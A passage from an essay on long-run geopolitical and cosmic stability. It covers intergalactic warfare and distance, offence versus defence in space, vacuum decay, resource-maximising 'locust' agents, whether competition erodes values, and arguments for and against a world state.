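Distance might make the yearly risk low enough for stability to last where better control can't, because an attack that takes a million years to arrive is hard to aim. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin summarises an analysis by AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two civilisations that each use the energy of a whole galaxy. It assumes both have reached technological maturity and nothing can travel faster than light. The galaxies are the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart, about as close as large galaxies get.

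The attacker has three kinds of weapon.

| Weapon | Why it is dangerous | How the defender survives |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers powered by many stars | They give no warning, because the light that would reveal the attack is the attack | The attacker aims using information that will be 5 million years old on impact, so anything that moves unpredictably is safe |
| Projectiles at close to the speed of light | They can steer towards moving targets as they approach | At 90% of light speed they arrive over 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and a small push makes them miss |
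| Invasion fleets | They could build a base in the defender's galaxy | They have to slow down for thousands of years in full view, then fight an enemy with all its industry at hand |

The laser is more dangerous than the last column suggests. At 10³⁵ watts, it could deliver the 10³² joules needed to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. Because stars and planets follow predictable paths, a cautious civilisation would have to take its stars apart for fuel and live in billions of small, moving habitats. Attacking it would then be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". Millidge concludes that the attacker would probably spend more than it could gain. Wiblin expects the universe to end up stably divided, with each galaxy kept by whoever settles it first.

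The argument is good within its limits, because it depends mainly on the speed of light and the emptiness of space, which neither side can overcome with new technology if the known laws of physics are right. But it applies to a very advanced and very cautious defender far from its enemies, whereas humanity lives on one planet with a predictable orbit.

Within a single solar system, the attacker may have the advantage instead. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in military technology, in moving and supplying spacecraft and in tracking objects in orbit all favour the attacker today. *Space settlement and the time of perils* quotes a warning from the political scientist Daniel Deudney that giant lasers might cross the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. Deudney thinks the outer solar system is too far away for such instant destruction.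 If A, B and C all live around one star, distance gives them little of the protection it would give powers in separate galaxies.

In the online discussion of Carlsmith's 2025 talk, one commenter puts the chance that defence mostly has the advantage in space at about 80%. Things in space are far apart, so whoever reaches some resources first can protect them with a small fraction of what an attacker would have to send. The commenter also raises the objection that the most efficient large structures may be too slow to dodge attacks. Defence would then require a large sacrifice, because the owner would have to do without those structures. The 80% is one person's judgement with no calculation behind it, though the reasons resemble Millidge's.

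The commenter counts vacuum decay separately, because nobody gains territory from it, and thinks there is about a 40% chance that someone could cause it. If so, spreading out could make things worse, since distance protects C from conquest but not from an accident elsewhere. JordanStone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that with enough independent civilisations, one will almost inevitably set off something that destroys the whole galaxy. If a billion settled star systems each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so every year, the galaxy would face a risk of 0.1% a year and have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

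A reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* points out that in 100 to 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut off the Local Group, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda, from everything outside it. After that, no attack or accident outside the group could reach it. The reply also suggests that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light might be out of one another's reach much sooner. But light sent after a probe would still catch up with it, unless the expansion had already carried the probe too far away.

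After 100 billion years, powers in different groups of galaxies would pose no risk to each other, so the sum of all their yearly risks would be finite. To have a 90% chance of staying stable until then, they would need an average risk of about one in a trillion a year. Powers that share the Local Group would never get this protection from one another.

### Locusts

If whoever settles a place first keeps it, long-run peace depends a lot on who is fastest. The fastest might be "locusts", hypothetical agents that value only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Carlsmith's talk is largely about them.

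They matter because of the strategy-stealing assumption, a hopeful idea that Carlsmith traces to an essay by Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do. For example, someone who wants to make people happy and a rival machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible both need resources first, so they can gather them in the same way and differ only in how they use them at the end.

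This breaks down against locusts. Carlsmith imagines that burning up a galaxy would get a fleet to the next one 1% faster. The paperclip machine wouldn't do it, because it would have nothing left to make into paperclips, and neither would anyone who wanted a home for people. Locusts always would. At 90% of the speed of light, a fleet travelling 10 million light years would arrive about 100,000 years earlier if it were 1% faster. That should be enough time to set up the defences that make a settled galaxy hard to take.

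A treaty wouldn't help either. Ordinary rivals in an arms race would all rather stop, but locusts wouldn't because waste is their goal.

Less extreme rivals could have an edge too. Carlsmith mentions agents that are willing to lie, that don't have frail humans to protect, or that save money by not caring how their values change. When an audience member asked about agents that are only partly locusts, Carlsmith said the pressure would be in the same direction. Even a small advantage adds up if it lasts. A group that starts with 1% of the world's resources and grows 0.1% a year faster than everyone else will have half of them in about 4,600 years.

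Carlsmith admits that the argument is a little unfair, since it assumes the worst possible rival from all imaginable values, and real competition may never produce one. The commenter who favours defence also thinks Carlsmith overestimates the damage, because if defence has an 80% chance of winning, letting locusts run free would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. That figure seems too low, because it leaves out everything the locusts could reach before anyone else.

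### Whether competition would destroy what people value

Millidge is more hopeful about competition, both on Earth and between galaxies. Millidge argues that fierce competition produced kindness, friendship and curiosity, although people often assume that enough of it would wear these values away until only ruthless growth was left. Groups whose members helped one another beat groups whose members didn't, and anger at cheats stopped them from taking advantage of the help. Other social animals have similar feelings for similar reasons, so a world of competing AI systems might develop values people would recognise.

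Competition doesn't have to produce a single winner. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet many kinds coexist. One reason is that when one kind becomes common, the others gain more by evolving ways to beat it. B and C do something similar when they ally against A.

Millidge's conditions for this include roughly equal power, repeated dealings, good memories and something to gain from trade. The three-power world roughly meets the first, but advanced AI could undermine some of the others. A system that could always calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it would have no use for a general rule against cheating, and systems that could merge wouldn't need to learn to live together.

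The argument gives some reason to doubt that unlimited competition ends in an empty world, but it mainly explains why powers would be decent to partners who can help or hurt them. Carlsmith points out that this isn't the same as being kind to the weak. C, with 80 units, might benefit, but people with nothing to bargain with might not.

### The case for a world state

If independent powers can't get the risk low enough, the remaining option is to stop having independent powers. In 1947 the American writer James Burnham argued that nuclear weapons would either destroy civilisation or lead to a world empire that controlled them all.

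Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, defend the milder claim that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If the risk stayed the same every century, the chance of either happening within a thousand years would be 84%.

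They think the risk would fall under a world system of governance, meaning global institutions that can settle disputes between states and that most people accept as legitimate. Such a system would make war between great powers less likely. States would also have less reason to rush dangerous research, as the Soviet Union did with a biological weapons programme that accidentally released anthrax in 1979, and would find it easier to cooperate against pandemics and asteroids.

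Jebari and Adler concede that it is hard to predict how far the risk would fall, and that it might not reach zero. This is a serious gap, because a one-off fall isn't enough for stability to last indefinitely. They answer that the fall would at least give humanity time to find other ways of reducing the risk.

Such a system might also come late. The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable, because people and nations want a secure right to be recognised as equals and only a world state can enforce that right. He guesses it will take about 200 years. At the experts' rate of 0.25% a year, there is a 39% chance of a nuclear catastrophe before then.

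A world system of governance could leave nations separate. Deudney prefers an arrangement in which they can't use their most destructive weapons without the agreement of several independent authorities. This could suit A, B and C, since all three would still exist. But it would be hard to decide whose agreement to require. If C needed A's agreement to launch its missiles, A could veto retaliation against itself, and C would have no deterrent against A. The arrangement would change little if C controlled all the authorities that had to agree.

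A true world state would end the independence of all three powers. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require strict limits on competition, at least with locusts, but finds the means frightening. A government strong enough to stop any dangerous rival from emerging might turn totalitarian. It might also be merely incompetent, or so afraid of change that nobody learned anything new. Carlsmith compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

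These dangers also add up over time. Suppose the three powers can keep the yearly risk of catastrophe to the superforecasters' 0.05%, and that a world state would cut it to 0.01%. For someone who thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as catastrophic war, the world state is safer only if its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny is below 0.04% a year. Even at that rate, the chance of tyranny within a thousand years would be about a third. We have no record from which to estimate the actual yearly chance.
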